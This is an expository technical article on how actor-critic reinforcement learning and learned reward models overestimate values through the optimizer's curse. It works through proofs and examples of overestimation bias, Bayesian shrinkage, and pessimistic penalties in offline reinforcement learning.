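# The optimizer's curse in actor-critic learning, and pessimism as a defense

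## Actors, learned judges and the optimizer's curse

Actor-critic methods are a family of algorithms in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. They train two models together, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The actor learns to favour actions that the critic scores highly. Because the critic's estimates contain errors, these include overestimated actions as well as good ones. The overestimated actions bring less reward than predicted, a disappointment that decision analysts call the *optimizer's curse*. A common defence in reinforcement learning is *pessimism*, which means scoring an option below its best estimate, by more where the estimate is less certain. The same concern applies whenever engineers train one model to raise a score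 that another model gives it, as they do with image generators and language models.

### The actor-critic loop

A program might have to learn to make a simulated one-legged robot hop. The *state* $s$ is what the program observes at one moment, such as the angles and speeds of the joints. The *action* $a$ is the set of forces the program applies to the joints. After each action, the simulator returns a new state $s'$ and a *reward* $r$, a number that might measure forward progress. A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule that turns states into actions.

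The measure of performance is the sum of rewards over time, with a reward $k$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100. The value function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum if the program takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$ from then on.

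Nobody knows this function in advance, so the critic has to learn it. One way is to let the robot hop to the end of many runs and average the totals, which is slow and noisy. Critics usually take a shortcut, which Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, set out before their own results. The value of an action must equal the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of what comes next. So the algorithm trains the critic towards the target

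$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \qquad a' = \pi(s').$$

The $Q$ on the right is the critic's own estimate, usually from a slightly older copy of the network. Training an estimate towards a target that contains another of the same model's estimates is called *bootstrapping*. It greatly reduces the data needed, but it also carries errors from one estimate into another. Suppose the reward is 1 and the critic values the next step at 50 when the true value is 40. The target is then 50.5, which is 9.9 too high, and training pulls the estimate for the earlier step up towards it. The lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic* quote a passage from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook that reserves the word "critic" for value functions that bootstrap, because bootstrapping introduces bias and a lasting dependence on the approximation's quality.

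The actor is a second network, with parameters $\phi$. Forces on a joint vary continuously, so there is no list of actions to run through and compare. The actor moves uphill instead. In the version that Fujimoto and colleagues use, the direction of the step is

$$\nabla_\phi J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\nabla_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\phi(s)}\ \nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(s)\right],$$

where $J$ is the expected return, the discounted sum of rewards from the start. The first factor is the slope of the value with respect to the action: which way to change the forces so that the value rises. The second factor translates that change into changes of the actor's parameters. The updated actor then behaves a little differently, its behaviour yields new data, the critic trains on them, and the loop starts again.

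The formula is correct for the true value function. In practice the learned critic stands in for it, and the slope of a learned critic is the true slope plus the slope of its error. The actor follows the sum of the two and has no means of separating them. (Q-learning, an older method that does without an actor and simply takes the highest-valued action from a list, overestimates for a closely related reason.)

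### Other judges that a model learns to please

A *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, also consists of two networks. The *generator* turns random numbers into outputs such as pictures of faces. The *discriminator* receives a mixture of real photographs and generated pictures and estimates the probability that each is real. Training alternates between the two networks. The discriminator learns to separate real pictures from generated ones, and the generator changes its pictures in whichever direction raises the discriminator's score. The gradient for this change runs through the discriminator, much as an actor's gradient runs through a critic. But a standard GAN has no bootstrapping. The discriminator learns from correct labels, because the training program tracks which pictures came from the generator.

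With language models, the judge is a *reward model*. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines it as a function that maps a prompt and a response to a number, with higher numbers for preferable responses to the same prompt. "Preferable" can mean that people like the response better or, in mathematics and coding, that it is correct. Developers can use the score to train the language model, which is then the actor. They can also leave the model unchanged and use *best-of-N* sampling, which draws N responses, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score.

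*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on making best-of-N safer, distinguishes the learned score $\hat r$ from the true quality $r^{\star}$. The two may agree closely on typical responses but differ on unusual ones, and taking the maximum over many drafts is a good way to find unusual ones. Best-of-N is useful for thinking about the whole problem because it only involves choosing the largest of N noisy estimates, with no gradient or sequence of states. Decision analysts had studied that situation long before anyone sampled from a language model.

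### Three worthless options and a winner at 0.85

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered an analyst who estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be correct on average over many repetitions, the recommended option will on average be worth less than its estimate. The bias comes from the selection, since an option is more likely to have the highest estimate if its value was overestimated.

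Others had described the effect earlier. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces the auction version to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three oil-company engineers who pointed out in 1971 that the firm that wins a drilling lease tends to be one whose experts guessed too high. In 1984, Harrison and March introduced the term *postdecision surprise* for the gap between what a choice delivers and what the decision maker expected.

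*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's first example, in which three options are all worth 0. The estimates are independent and normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of three such estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who chooses the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The disappointment is proportional to the standard deviation, so if the estimates have a standard deviation of \$10 million, the average disappointment is \$8.5 million.

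The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, but at a slowing rate. It is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With 30 it is around 2, according to a figure from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook quoted in the essay *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. An actor that adjusts continuous forces, or a language model that can write any text, has far more than 30 options, but the options' errors are not independent, so these numbers do not carry over directly.

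The general proof is short and needs neither normal distributions nor independence. Write $V_i$ for the estimate of option $i$ and $\mu_i$ for its true value. Let $k$ be the option with the highest estimate and $m$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$V_k - \mu_k \;\ge\; V_m - \mu_k \;\ge\; V_m - \mu_m.$$

- The first step holds because $k$ has the highest estimate.
- The second holds because $m$ has the highest true value.
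- The right-hand side averages zero, because the identity of $m$ does not depend on the estimates and $V_m$ is unbiased.

The left-hand side, which is the disappointment, therefore averages zero or more.

Three equal options are a bad case, because any differences between their estimates are error. Smith and Winkler also simulated options with true values of $-\Delta$, 0 and $+\Delta$, but the simulation contained an error, and they replaced the disappointment figures in a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22 with $\Delta = 1$, and 0.21 rather than 0.05 with $\Delta = 2$. The figure of 0.85 for equal options is unchanged. The curse still fades as the options move apart, but much more slowly than the 2006 article suggested.

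The bias also depends on how the errors are correlated. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst picks that one. If the errors always agree, the chance is 50% and the bias disappears. A judge's errors therefore contribute to the curse only to the extent that they vary from option to option.

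### A wrong number or a wrong choice

The analyst may still have chosen well. In the example with three worthless options, no other choice would have been better. Gelman (2026) makes this point about decision trees in *The optimizer's curse*. Choosing the better-looking branch at each fork is sensible, but adding up the estimates of the chosen branches overstates the tree's value.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, quantify the distinction for companies that test several versions of a product and launch the best performer. They measure how far the winner's estimated value lies above the winner's true value, and how far it lies above the true value of the best version. The difference between the two is the *regret*, which is what the company loses by launching the wrong version. Regret depends only on which version wins, so a correction that makes the estimate less biased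 does not necessarily reduce regret. In their simulations, uncorrected estimates kept regret lowest, while no single method was always best at estimating the winner's value.

One such correction changes the estimated value of the chosen option but not the choice itself. It uses one set of measurements to choose and a second, independent set to estimate the winner's value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that this removes the bias. The drawback is that the measurements held back for the estimate can't also be used to choose.

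An inflated estimate may be harmless in a one-off decision, but it is less likely to be harmless in actor-critic learning because of bootstrapping. The estimate for the chosen action becomes part of the training target for the previous step, so an overestimate can change later choices.

Inflation also makes the choice itself worse when some estimates are much noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on the first box reads 50 and is exact. The other nine boxes hold 45 coins each, but their labels carry an error equal to the difference between the rolls of two 20-sided dice, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Choosing the box marked 60 therefore yields five fewer coins than choosing the first box.

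### Shrinkage is not pessimism

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Before looking at the estimates, the analyst writes down a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true values. The analyst also states how accurate the estimates are. The analyst then uses Bayes' rule to combine the two into a revised distribution for each option, and ranks the options by the means of these distributions.

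With normal distributions the adjustment is a one-line formula. If the prior has mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\tau^2$, and an option has estimate $V$ with standard error $s$, the revised estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \mu_0 + b\,(V - \mu_0), \qquad b = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}.$$

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because the factor $b$ lies between 0 and 1 and pulls every estimate towards the prior mean. *SAGE* (2026), which applies it to automatic prompt tuning for language models, notes that a precise measurement keeps nearly all of its observed value, while a very noisy one ends up close to the prior mean. In the coin-box example, the nine noisy labels average 48.6 and vary hardly more than they would from the dice alone. Shrinking them towards that average lowers the 60 to about 49, so the exact box at 50 now has the highest estimate.

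If the prior is right, shrinkage fixes both problems. The revised estimate is an option's average true value given all the analyst's measurements. Picking the option with the highest revised estimate uses no further information, so that option is worth its revised estimate on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that choices based on the revised estimates are, on average, at least as good as those based on the raw estimates.

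The weak point is the prior. Ben-Haim asks where the analyst is supposed to get these distributions. Choosing a very wide prior to express ignorance does not help, because it makes $b$ close to 1, so the estimates barely move and the curse remains. The exception is when the true values really are that widely spread, but then the analyst seldom picks the wrong option anyway.

Pessimism needs no prior mean. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, the judge's score becomes $\hat r - \lambda\alpha$, where $\alpha$ measures the estimate's uncertainty and $\lambda$ is the weight on that uncertainty. Both methods mark down the noisy 60, but they are different, as an example with two options shows. Suppose the prior variance is 1. Option A has an estimate of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.2, and option B has an estimate of 1.5 with a standard error of 1.0.

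| | Raw estimate | Shrunk, prior mean 0 | Shrunk, prior mean 2 | Minus one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1.0 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.8 |
| Option B | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| Choice | B | A | B | A |

The factor $b$ is $1/1.04$, or about 0.96, for A and 0.5 for B. With a prior mean of 0, shrinkage halves B's estimate and A wins. With a prior mean of 2, shrinkage raises both estimates, B's by more, because options of this sort are usually better than B's estimate suggests. B wins when the prior mean is above about 0.46. Subtracting one standard error never raises a score, and A wins under that rule whatever the analyst believes about options in general.

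Pessimism therefore treats unfamiliar options as if they were mostly poor. When they are, it agrees with shrinkage, but when they are mostly good, it can lead to worse choices. With a prior mean of 2, choosing A over B gives up 0.71 on average. Pessimistic scores are also biased estimates of value. Subtracting one standard error from the estimate for each of the three worthless options gives the winner an average score of $-0.15$, slightly below its true value of 0. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, subtracting a margin lowers every score by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking.

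Pessimism also requires a judgment from outside the data, because somebody has to set $\lambda$. Subtracting only half a standard error gives scores of 0.9 for A and 1.0 for B, so B wins again. If the margin is large enough that the true value of every option very probably lies above its reduced score, each score is a *lower confidence bound*, and whoever picks the option with the highest score will very probably get at least that much.

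## Proofs that maximizing a learned critic inflates its values

The optimizer's curse is easiest to prove for Q-learning, because its training target contains an explicit maximum:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

Each such update is a *backup*, which carries value from a state back to the one before it. Suppose that every estimate at the next state equals the true value $Q(a)$ plus an error $e_a$, and that each error averages zero. As in the general proof of the curse, the highest estimate is at least as large as the estimate for the truly best action, so

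$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a\,(Q(a) + e_a)\right] \;\ge\; \max_a Q(a).$$

The two sides are equal only if the best action has the highest estimate every time. Otherwise the target is too high on average.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large this bias can be. They took a state with $n$ equally good actions, whose errors are independent and uniformly distributed between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The largest of $n$ uniform draws between 0 and 1 averages $n/(n+1)$. Stretching the interval to run from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ turns this into $2\varepsilon n/(n+1) - \varepsilon$, and the target then multiplies the result by the discount factor:

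$$\text{bias of one backup} = \gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

With ten actions, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bias is $0.99 \times 9/11$, or about 0.81. With two actions it is 0.33.

The bias is again largest when all actions are equally good, and it is zero when the best action's error range does not overlap any other action's. Thrun and Schwartz expected robot navigation to be close to the worst case, because many movements lead to similarly good places. They expected less bias in games, where few moves are good.

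These differences between states can do more harm than the inflation. Adding the same amount to every value would leave preferences unchanged. But suppose state X offers ten actions worth 10 each, while state Y offers one action worth 10.5 and nine worth 5. With errors between $-1$ and 1, the highest estimate averages 10.82 at X and 10.5 at Y. A program that can step to either state will tend to prefer X, even though the best action there is worth 0.5 less.

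*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that overestimation does not require the errors to be independent, uniformly distributed or even random. If $m$ actions have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have a mean square of $C > 0$, then the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$.

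To prove the bound, let $M$ be the largest error and consider the gaps $M - e_a$, none of which is negative. The gaps add up to $mM$, and their squares add up to $mM^2 + mC$. The sum of the squares of nonnegative numbers never exceeds the square of their sum, so $mM^2 + mC \le m^2M^2$, which rearranges to the bound.

With ten actions and $C = 1$, the minimum excess is $1/3$, which occurs when nine estimates are $1/3$ too high and the tenth is 3 too low. This minimum falls as the number of actions grows only because it comes from contrived cases like this one.

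### How 0.81 becomes 81

A bias of 0.81 would matter little on a scale where values run to 100. But the inflated estimate enters the target for the previous state, where another maximum adds its own 0.81. If every state has the same bias $B$ once the process settles, then

$$B = \gamma B + 0.81, \qquad\text{so}\qquad B = \frac{0.81}{1 - 0.99} = 81.$$

The bias accumulates over many backups. Along a single path, it is 0.81 after one backup, 1.61 after two and about 51 after a hundred. The total also depends heavily on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same errors add up to only about 7.4. The figure of 81 is a worst case, since it requires ten tied actions at every state and fresh errors at every backup.

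Thrun and Schwartz used this accumulation to show when Q-learning should fail. In their example, the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. The correct values rise as the program approaches the goal, because less discounting remains. The accumulated bias has the opposite pattern, because estimates far from the goal have passed through more maxima. Writing $c$ for $\varepsilon(n-1)/(n+1)$, they proved that the bias outweighs the discounting when

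$$\gamma > \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

The estimated values then fall on the way to the goal, so following them does not lead the program there. With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, the threshold for the discount factor is about 0.94, so the common setting of 0.99 is already too high. In the paper's simulated robot task, even the best of several approximation methods failed completely at 0.98 and above. One of the weaker methods often produced values 10 or more above their targets, although no true value could exceed 1.

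Compounding does not require a maximum. Fujimoto and colleagues consider any bootstrapped critic whose updates leave a residual $\delta$, the amount by which an estimate falls short of its target. Substituting each estimate into the one before gives

$$Q_\theta(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\,(r_i - \delta_i)\right].$$

The critic therefore learns the expected return minus the discounted sum of the residuals along the way. If every estimate is 0.1 above its target and $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is 10 too high. Residuals of mixed sign would partly cancel, but the policy reduces this cancellation by favouring actions whose estimates are above their targets.

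Bias can arise even in a lookup table with a separate entry for each state and action. In *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning*, Lee, Hu and He (2021) proved that if the initial errors average zero, the expected value of each entry never falls below the true optimum. They compare the real learner with an imaginary one that receives the same random noise. The imaginary learner's target always uses the estimate for the truly best next action, rather than selecting an action by its estimate, so its errors still average zero. The real learner's target uses the highest estimate, which is never smaller, so its values never drop below the imaginary learner's.

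This inflation can be temporary when the value estimates are stored in a table. Q-learning converges to the true values if the program keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. A neural network of fixed size usually retains some approximation error, so maximizing over its estimates can still select overestimates after long training.

### An actor that only follows the slope

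Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, under one assumption about the critic, small steps along the critic's gradient are enough to produce overestimation, even though the actor never computes a maximum over actions.

Their proof compares two updates that start from the same actor. The real update follows the slope of the learned critic $Q_\theta$ and leads to a policy $\pi_{\text{approx}}$. The hypothetical update follows the slope of the true value function $Q^{\pi}$, which nobody knows, and leads to $\pi_{\text{true}}$. Both steps have the same length $\alpha$. "True value" here means the value of taking the new policy's action once and then following the old policy, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. If $\alpha$ is small enough,

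$$\mathbb{E}[Q_\theta(s,\pi_{\text{approx}}(s))] \ge \mathbb{E}[Q_\theta(s,\pi_{\text{true}}(s))] \ge \mathbb{E}[Q^{\pi}(s,\pi_{\text{true}}(s))] \ge \mathbb{E}[Q^{\pi}(s,\pi_{\text{approx}}(s))].$$

- The first inequality holds because the real update moves in the direction that raises the critic's score fastest.
- The middle one is the assumption that the critic does not, on average, underestimate the truly improved policy.
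- The last holds because the hypothetical update moves in the direction that raises the true value fastest.

The chain of inequalities implies that the critic's value for the updated actor is at least as high as the true value. Smith and Winkler's proof for a one-off choice has the same structure, but its middle step follows from unbiased estimates. A critic in the middle of training may have any bias, so Fujimoto and colleagues have to assume that step.

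Suppose, for example, that a robot has two joints, a knee and an ankle, and the critic's value for the current action is exact. The true value rises by 1 per unit of force at the knee and does not depend on the ankle. The critic has the right slope for the knee but wrongly has a slope of 1 for the ankle too. A step of length 0.1 along the true slope would go entirely to the knee and gain 0.1, as the critic would predict. The actor instead follows the critic's slope and divides the step equally, with 0.071 for each joint. The critic predicts a gain of 0.141, but the real gain is 0.071.

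Without the assumption, the conclusion can fail. Imagine a critic that is 5 too low everywhere. Its slopes are correct, so the two updates coincide, and the critic underestimates the new policy by 5. The other two inequalities still imply something weaker:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_\theta - Q^{\pi}]_{\pi_{\text{approx}}} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[Q_\theta - Q^{\pi}]_{\pi_{\text{true}}}.$$

The critic's error is at least as high at the policy the actor reaches as at the policy it should have reached. This error is signed, so a higher error can be $-3$ instead of $-5$. A critic that starts low enough can therefore keep underestimating the true values while the actor exploits its errors.

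The proof also depends on the steps being equally long. Otherwise, a steeper true slope could carry the hypothetical update further, and even the learned critic might then score it higher. For steps of unequal length, Fujimoto and colleagues need the stricter condition that the critic is right on average for all policies along the first part of the path towards $\pi_{\text{true}}$. Even then, the theorem covers only a single small update and gives the direction of the bias but not its size, which could be tiny or zero. They argue, but do not prove, that small biases can grow over many updates, because the actor moves towards overrated actions and a poor critic may go on rating them highly.

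Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, gives an upper limit on the size of the bias for *soft* actor-critic methods. These methods pay the actor a bonus for keeping its choices random. In the analysis, a smooth version of the maximum replaces the hard one:

$$\tilde\alpha \log \int \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s',a')}{\tilde\alpha}\right) da'.$$

The parameter $\tilde\alpha$ describes how fully the actor exploits the critic, with lower values for fuller exploitation. Özalp treats each estimate as a random variable with mean $\mu$ and assumes that it is *sub-Gaussian*. This means, roughly, that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with some variance $\sigma^2$. The exponential gives extra weight to estimates that happen to be high, and under this assumption the effect is no greater than raising each action's mean by $\sigma^2/(2\tilde\alpha)$. The bias of one backup is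 therefore at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{2\tilde\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\max_{a'} \sigma^2(s',a')\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and both $\sigma$ and $\tilde\alpha$ equal to 1, the limit is about 0.5. Halving $\sigma$ cuts it to a quarter, and halving $\tilde\alpha$ doubles it. The limit becomes loose for an actor that exploits the critic fully, because it grows without bound as $\tilde\alpha$ approaches zero, whereas Thrun and Schwartz's bias cannot exceed $\varepsilon$.

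### Noise, a model of the wrong form and unfamiliar inputs

Özalp's formula measures the bias relative to a backup of the mean estimate $\mu$. It leaves out any error in $\mu$ itself, so for a critic that makes exactly the same mistake every time, $\sigma = 0$ and the limit is zero. Such a mistake can arise because the model's form cannot represent the truth or because the training data contain few examples of the actions in question. The optimizer can exploit both kinds of error as readily as random noise.

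Van Hasselt and colleagues demonstrated this without any noise. They gave ten actions identical true values and fitted a polynomial to each action's exact values at a different set of states. Polynomials of degree six were not flexible enough to match even the sampled values. A more flexible model can replace this error with another. Polynomials of degree nine could match the sampled values but made larger errors between them, and the overestimation grew. With both degrees, the highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere.

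Choosing the decision that a learned model rates highest can inflate its predicted value without limit, even when the model fits its data almost perfectly. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) proved this in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* for the simpler problem of fitting a model to past decisions, which is like training a critic without bootstrapping, and then choosing the decision with the best prediction.

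Their first construction has a single treatment level $t$ between 0 and 1, such as a dose. The benefit rises linearly from 0 at $t = 0$ to a peak $y_{\max}$ at $t_0$, then falls linearly to 0 at $t = 1$. An analyst has unlimited, noise-free data from doses chosen uniformly at random, and fits a straight line through the origin. The line slopes upwards, so the analyst recommends the full dose and expects a benefit of $(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}/2$, but the actual benefit is 0.

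With a peak of 100 at $t_0 = 0.99$, the expected benefit is 99.5. Yet the model's mean squared error on the randomized data is only about 33, while the variance of the outcomes is 833, so the model appears to explain 96% of the variation. As the peak rises, the mean squared error goes to zero and the disappointment goes to infinity, provided the final drop narrows fast enough.

Fitting another line to a second dataset would not reveal the problem, because the second line would be the same. New data removes the bias only if the analyst uses it to measure the chosen dose directly. Two critics of the same unsuitable form could likewise produce the same wrong value, and the match would look like certainty.

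Bastani and colleagues' other construction uses a model of the correct form. People with a characteristic $x$, normally distributed around 0, go to place A or place B. The average outcome is $bx$ in both places, so the assignment makes no difference. In the data, nearly everybody went to B, so it is hard to tell an effect of $x$ in both places from an effect in B alone. *Ridge regression*, a standard method that penalizes large coefficients, divides the effect equally between the two explanations. The model then correctly predicts $bx$ for B but wrongly predicts $bx/2$ for A.

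For people with negative $x$, A now appears better than B. The model predicts an average gain of about $0.2b$ from sending them to A, but the actual gain is zero. The model is still accurate on data like its training set, because hardly anyone in that set went to A. In the proof, the dataset grows while A becomes rarer. The prediction error then goes to zero, but the false gain stays above about $0.13b$, and $b$ can be arbitrarily large.

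Both constructions are artificial. They show that a critic can be accurate on past data and still fail in this way, but not how often this happens. A more realistic simulation by the same researchers suggests that the problem also arises outside contrived cases. They modelled the placement of refugees in 43 American locations and set the outcomes so that no assignment could beat a random one. Evaluations based on the fitted models still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%.

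An actor-critic system can have all three sources of error at once: its returns may be noisy, its network may be too limited to represent the true values, and each policy change can lead to actions that are rare in the critic's data. More data of the same kind reduces the error from noise, but it does not fix the network's limits and helps little with the rare actions.

### Which actors are exposed

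The proof by Fujimoto and colleagues applies to actors that follow the slope of $Q$ with respect to the action. Soft actor-critic methods also train the actor to raise a critic's score, with the bonus for randomness added. Other algorithms try actions and make the successful ones more likely. For a sampled action $a$ with observed return $R$, the update is proportional to

$$\bigl(R - b(s)\bigr)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a \mid s),$$

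where the *baseline* $b(s)$ is an estimate of the return that the state usually brings. Subtracting it reduces noise. Errors in the baseline do not change the average update, because

$$\sum_a \pi_\phi(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a \mid s) = \nabla_\phi \sum_a \pi_\phi(a \mid s) = \nabla_\phi 1 = 0.$$

If the baseline is 50 too high, every action seems worse than expected, but the resulting changes cancel on average, so the error only makes the updates noisier. Bastani and colleagues describe the same property in a method that evaluates a new policy using records of an old one. The method subtracts a baseline prediction from each recorded outcome and adds back the baseline's average under the new policy. An inaccurate baseline increases the variance of the evaluation but doesn't bias it.

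*Proximal policy optimization*, or PPO, is a widely used algorithm that learns the value of states, not of individual actions, so the actor has no action-value gradient to follow. If $R$ is the full observed return, the value estimate serves only as a baseline. But many implementations replace the later part of the return with the estimated value of a state reached along the way. An action that leads to an overrated state then receives too much credit. PPO in this form avoids the mechanism in Fujimoto and colleagues' proof, but errors in its value estimates can still bias the actor.

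*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which developers use to train language models, has no learned critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It therefore has no value estimates to inflate and no bootstrapping that could turn an error of 0.81 into one of 81.

Neither algorithm corrects errors in the reward itself. If a reward model scores answers in a certain style 0.5 too high, the excess is part of $R$, not of the baseline, so it does not cancel. Training makes that style more common, even with unlimited samples. Here the error comes from a learned reward model rather than a learned critic. In the hopping task, the simulator computes the reward by a fixed formula, so the critic is the only learned evaluator.

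Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin note in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) that the optimizer's curse applies to the choice among whole policies even when the reward is exact. Testing the chosen policy on new samples removes that bias, but if the reward comes from a learned model, the new scores still include the model's errors.

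## Proofs about when pessimism helps

A critic, a reward model and a fitted dose-response curve all stand in for an objective that the learner cannot maximize directly. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a bound on the resulting loss that holds for any options and any source of estimates. Let $f$ be the true objective and $\hat f$ its stand-in, or *proxy*. Let $x^{\star}$ be the option with the highest true value and $\hat x$ the option with the highest estimate. For a finite set of options, the regret satisfies

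$$f(x^{\star}) - f(\hat x) \;\le\; \min_x \Big( \big[f(x^{\star}) - f(x)\big] + \big[f(x) - \hat f(x)\big] \Big) + \max_x \big(\hat f(x) - f(x)\big).$$

The proof compares $\hat x$ with an arbitrary option $x$. Since $\hat f(\hat x) \ge \hat f(x)$, the regret is at most $f(x^{\star}) - \hat f(x)$ plus the amount by which the proxy overestimates $\hat x$. That amount is at most the proxy's largest overestimate of any option. This bound holds for every $x$, so it holds for the $x$ that minimizes it.

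The minimum in the bound is small if there is at least one near-best option that the proxy does not badly underestimate. The maximum is small only if the proxy does not badly overestimate any option. The proxy could undervalue 999 of 1,000 good options and still lead to a good choice, as long as it scores the last one correctly. But a single bad option will be chosen if the proxy overestimates it enough. Ordinary training does not reflect this asymmetry, because squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally.

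Pessimism trades one part of the bound against the other. Suppose every estimate is within $u(x)$ of the truth, and the learner maximizes $\hat f(x) - \alpha u(x)$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This score is at most $(1+\alpha)u(x)$ too low and at most $(1-\alpha)u(x)$ too high, so

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \min_x \Big( f(x^{\star}) - f(x) + (1+\alpha)\,u(x) \Big) + (1-\alpha)\max_x u(x).$$

If the best option has an uncertainty of 0.05 and the least familiar option has an uncertainty of 1, the bound is at most 1.05 without a penalty, 0.575 with $\alpha = 0.5$, and 0.10 with $\alpha = 1$.

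Raising $\alpha$ to 1 never loosens this bound, since no option is more uncertain than the most uncertain one. But the bound describes a worst case, and Buckman and colleagues say that the optimal $\alpha$ generally lies between the extremes. They also argue, without proof, that real tasks tend to be close to the worst case for a learner without a penalty. Bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and the data contain little information about most of them, so the learner will probably pick a bad policy whose value it overestimates. This argument assumes that unfamiliar options are mostly poor, which is the same assumption that separated pessimism from shrinkage.

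### Pessimistic value iteration

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) applies the idea to sequences of decisions. It studies *offline reinforcement learning*, in which the learner has a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. The task lasts $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step.

Their algorithm, *pessimistic value iteration*, starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step $h$, it uses the data to estimate the reward of every action plus the value of the state that follows. It subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, limits the result to the range of rewards still available, and selects the action with the highest resulting value. Estimates for earlier steps use these reduced values, so the algorithm also marks down familiar actions that lead to unfamiliar situations.

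To analyse the loss, Jin and colleagues define an error $\iota_h(s,a)$. It is the correct backup of the learner's next-step values minus the learner's estimate $\hat Q_h(s,a)$, so it is positive when the estimate is too low. For the optimal policy $\pi^{\star}$ and the learned policy $\hat\pi$, the loss in expected total reward is exactly

$$-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h] \;+\; \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{\star}}[\iota_h] \;+\; \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{\star}}\big[\hat Q_h(s_h,\pi^{\star}) - \hat Q_h(s_h,\hat\pi)\big].$$

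- The first sum is the *spurious correlation*, the total overestimation along the path of the learned policy. The same data determine the errors and the policy, so this is the optimizer's curse, added up over the steps.
- The second is the *intrinsic uncertainty*, the total underestimation along the path of the optimal policy. That policy does not depend on the data, so no selection effect inflates this sum.
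- The third is the *optimization error*. It is zero or negative if the learner always takes the action with the highest estimate.

The penalty removes the spurious correlation, provided that it is a valid measure of uncertainty. "Valid" means that, with high probability, $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ is at least as large as the error of the estimated backup for every state, action and step at once. The penalized estimate is then never above the correct backup, so the first sum cannot be positive. It may be up to $2\Gamma_h$ below, because the estimated backup may already be $\Gamma_h$ too low before the algorithm subtracts another $\Gamma_h$. This leaves

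$$\text{loss} \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{\star}}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The bound depends only on the penalties along the optimal policy's path. If a task has ten steps and the penalty is 0.02 at each step of that path, the loss is at most 0.4 out of a possible 10, however large the penalties are elsewhere. The corresponding bound for a learner without a penalty also includes the largest uncertainty of any policy.

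The dataset need not cover the optimal policy, because the same argument works for any other policy used as the comparison. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that the bound on how far the learned policy falls short depends only on how much the method underestimates the comparison policy's value. Records of competent drivers are therefore enough to learn to drive about as well as those drivers, even if the records contain no perfect driver and few crashes.

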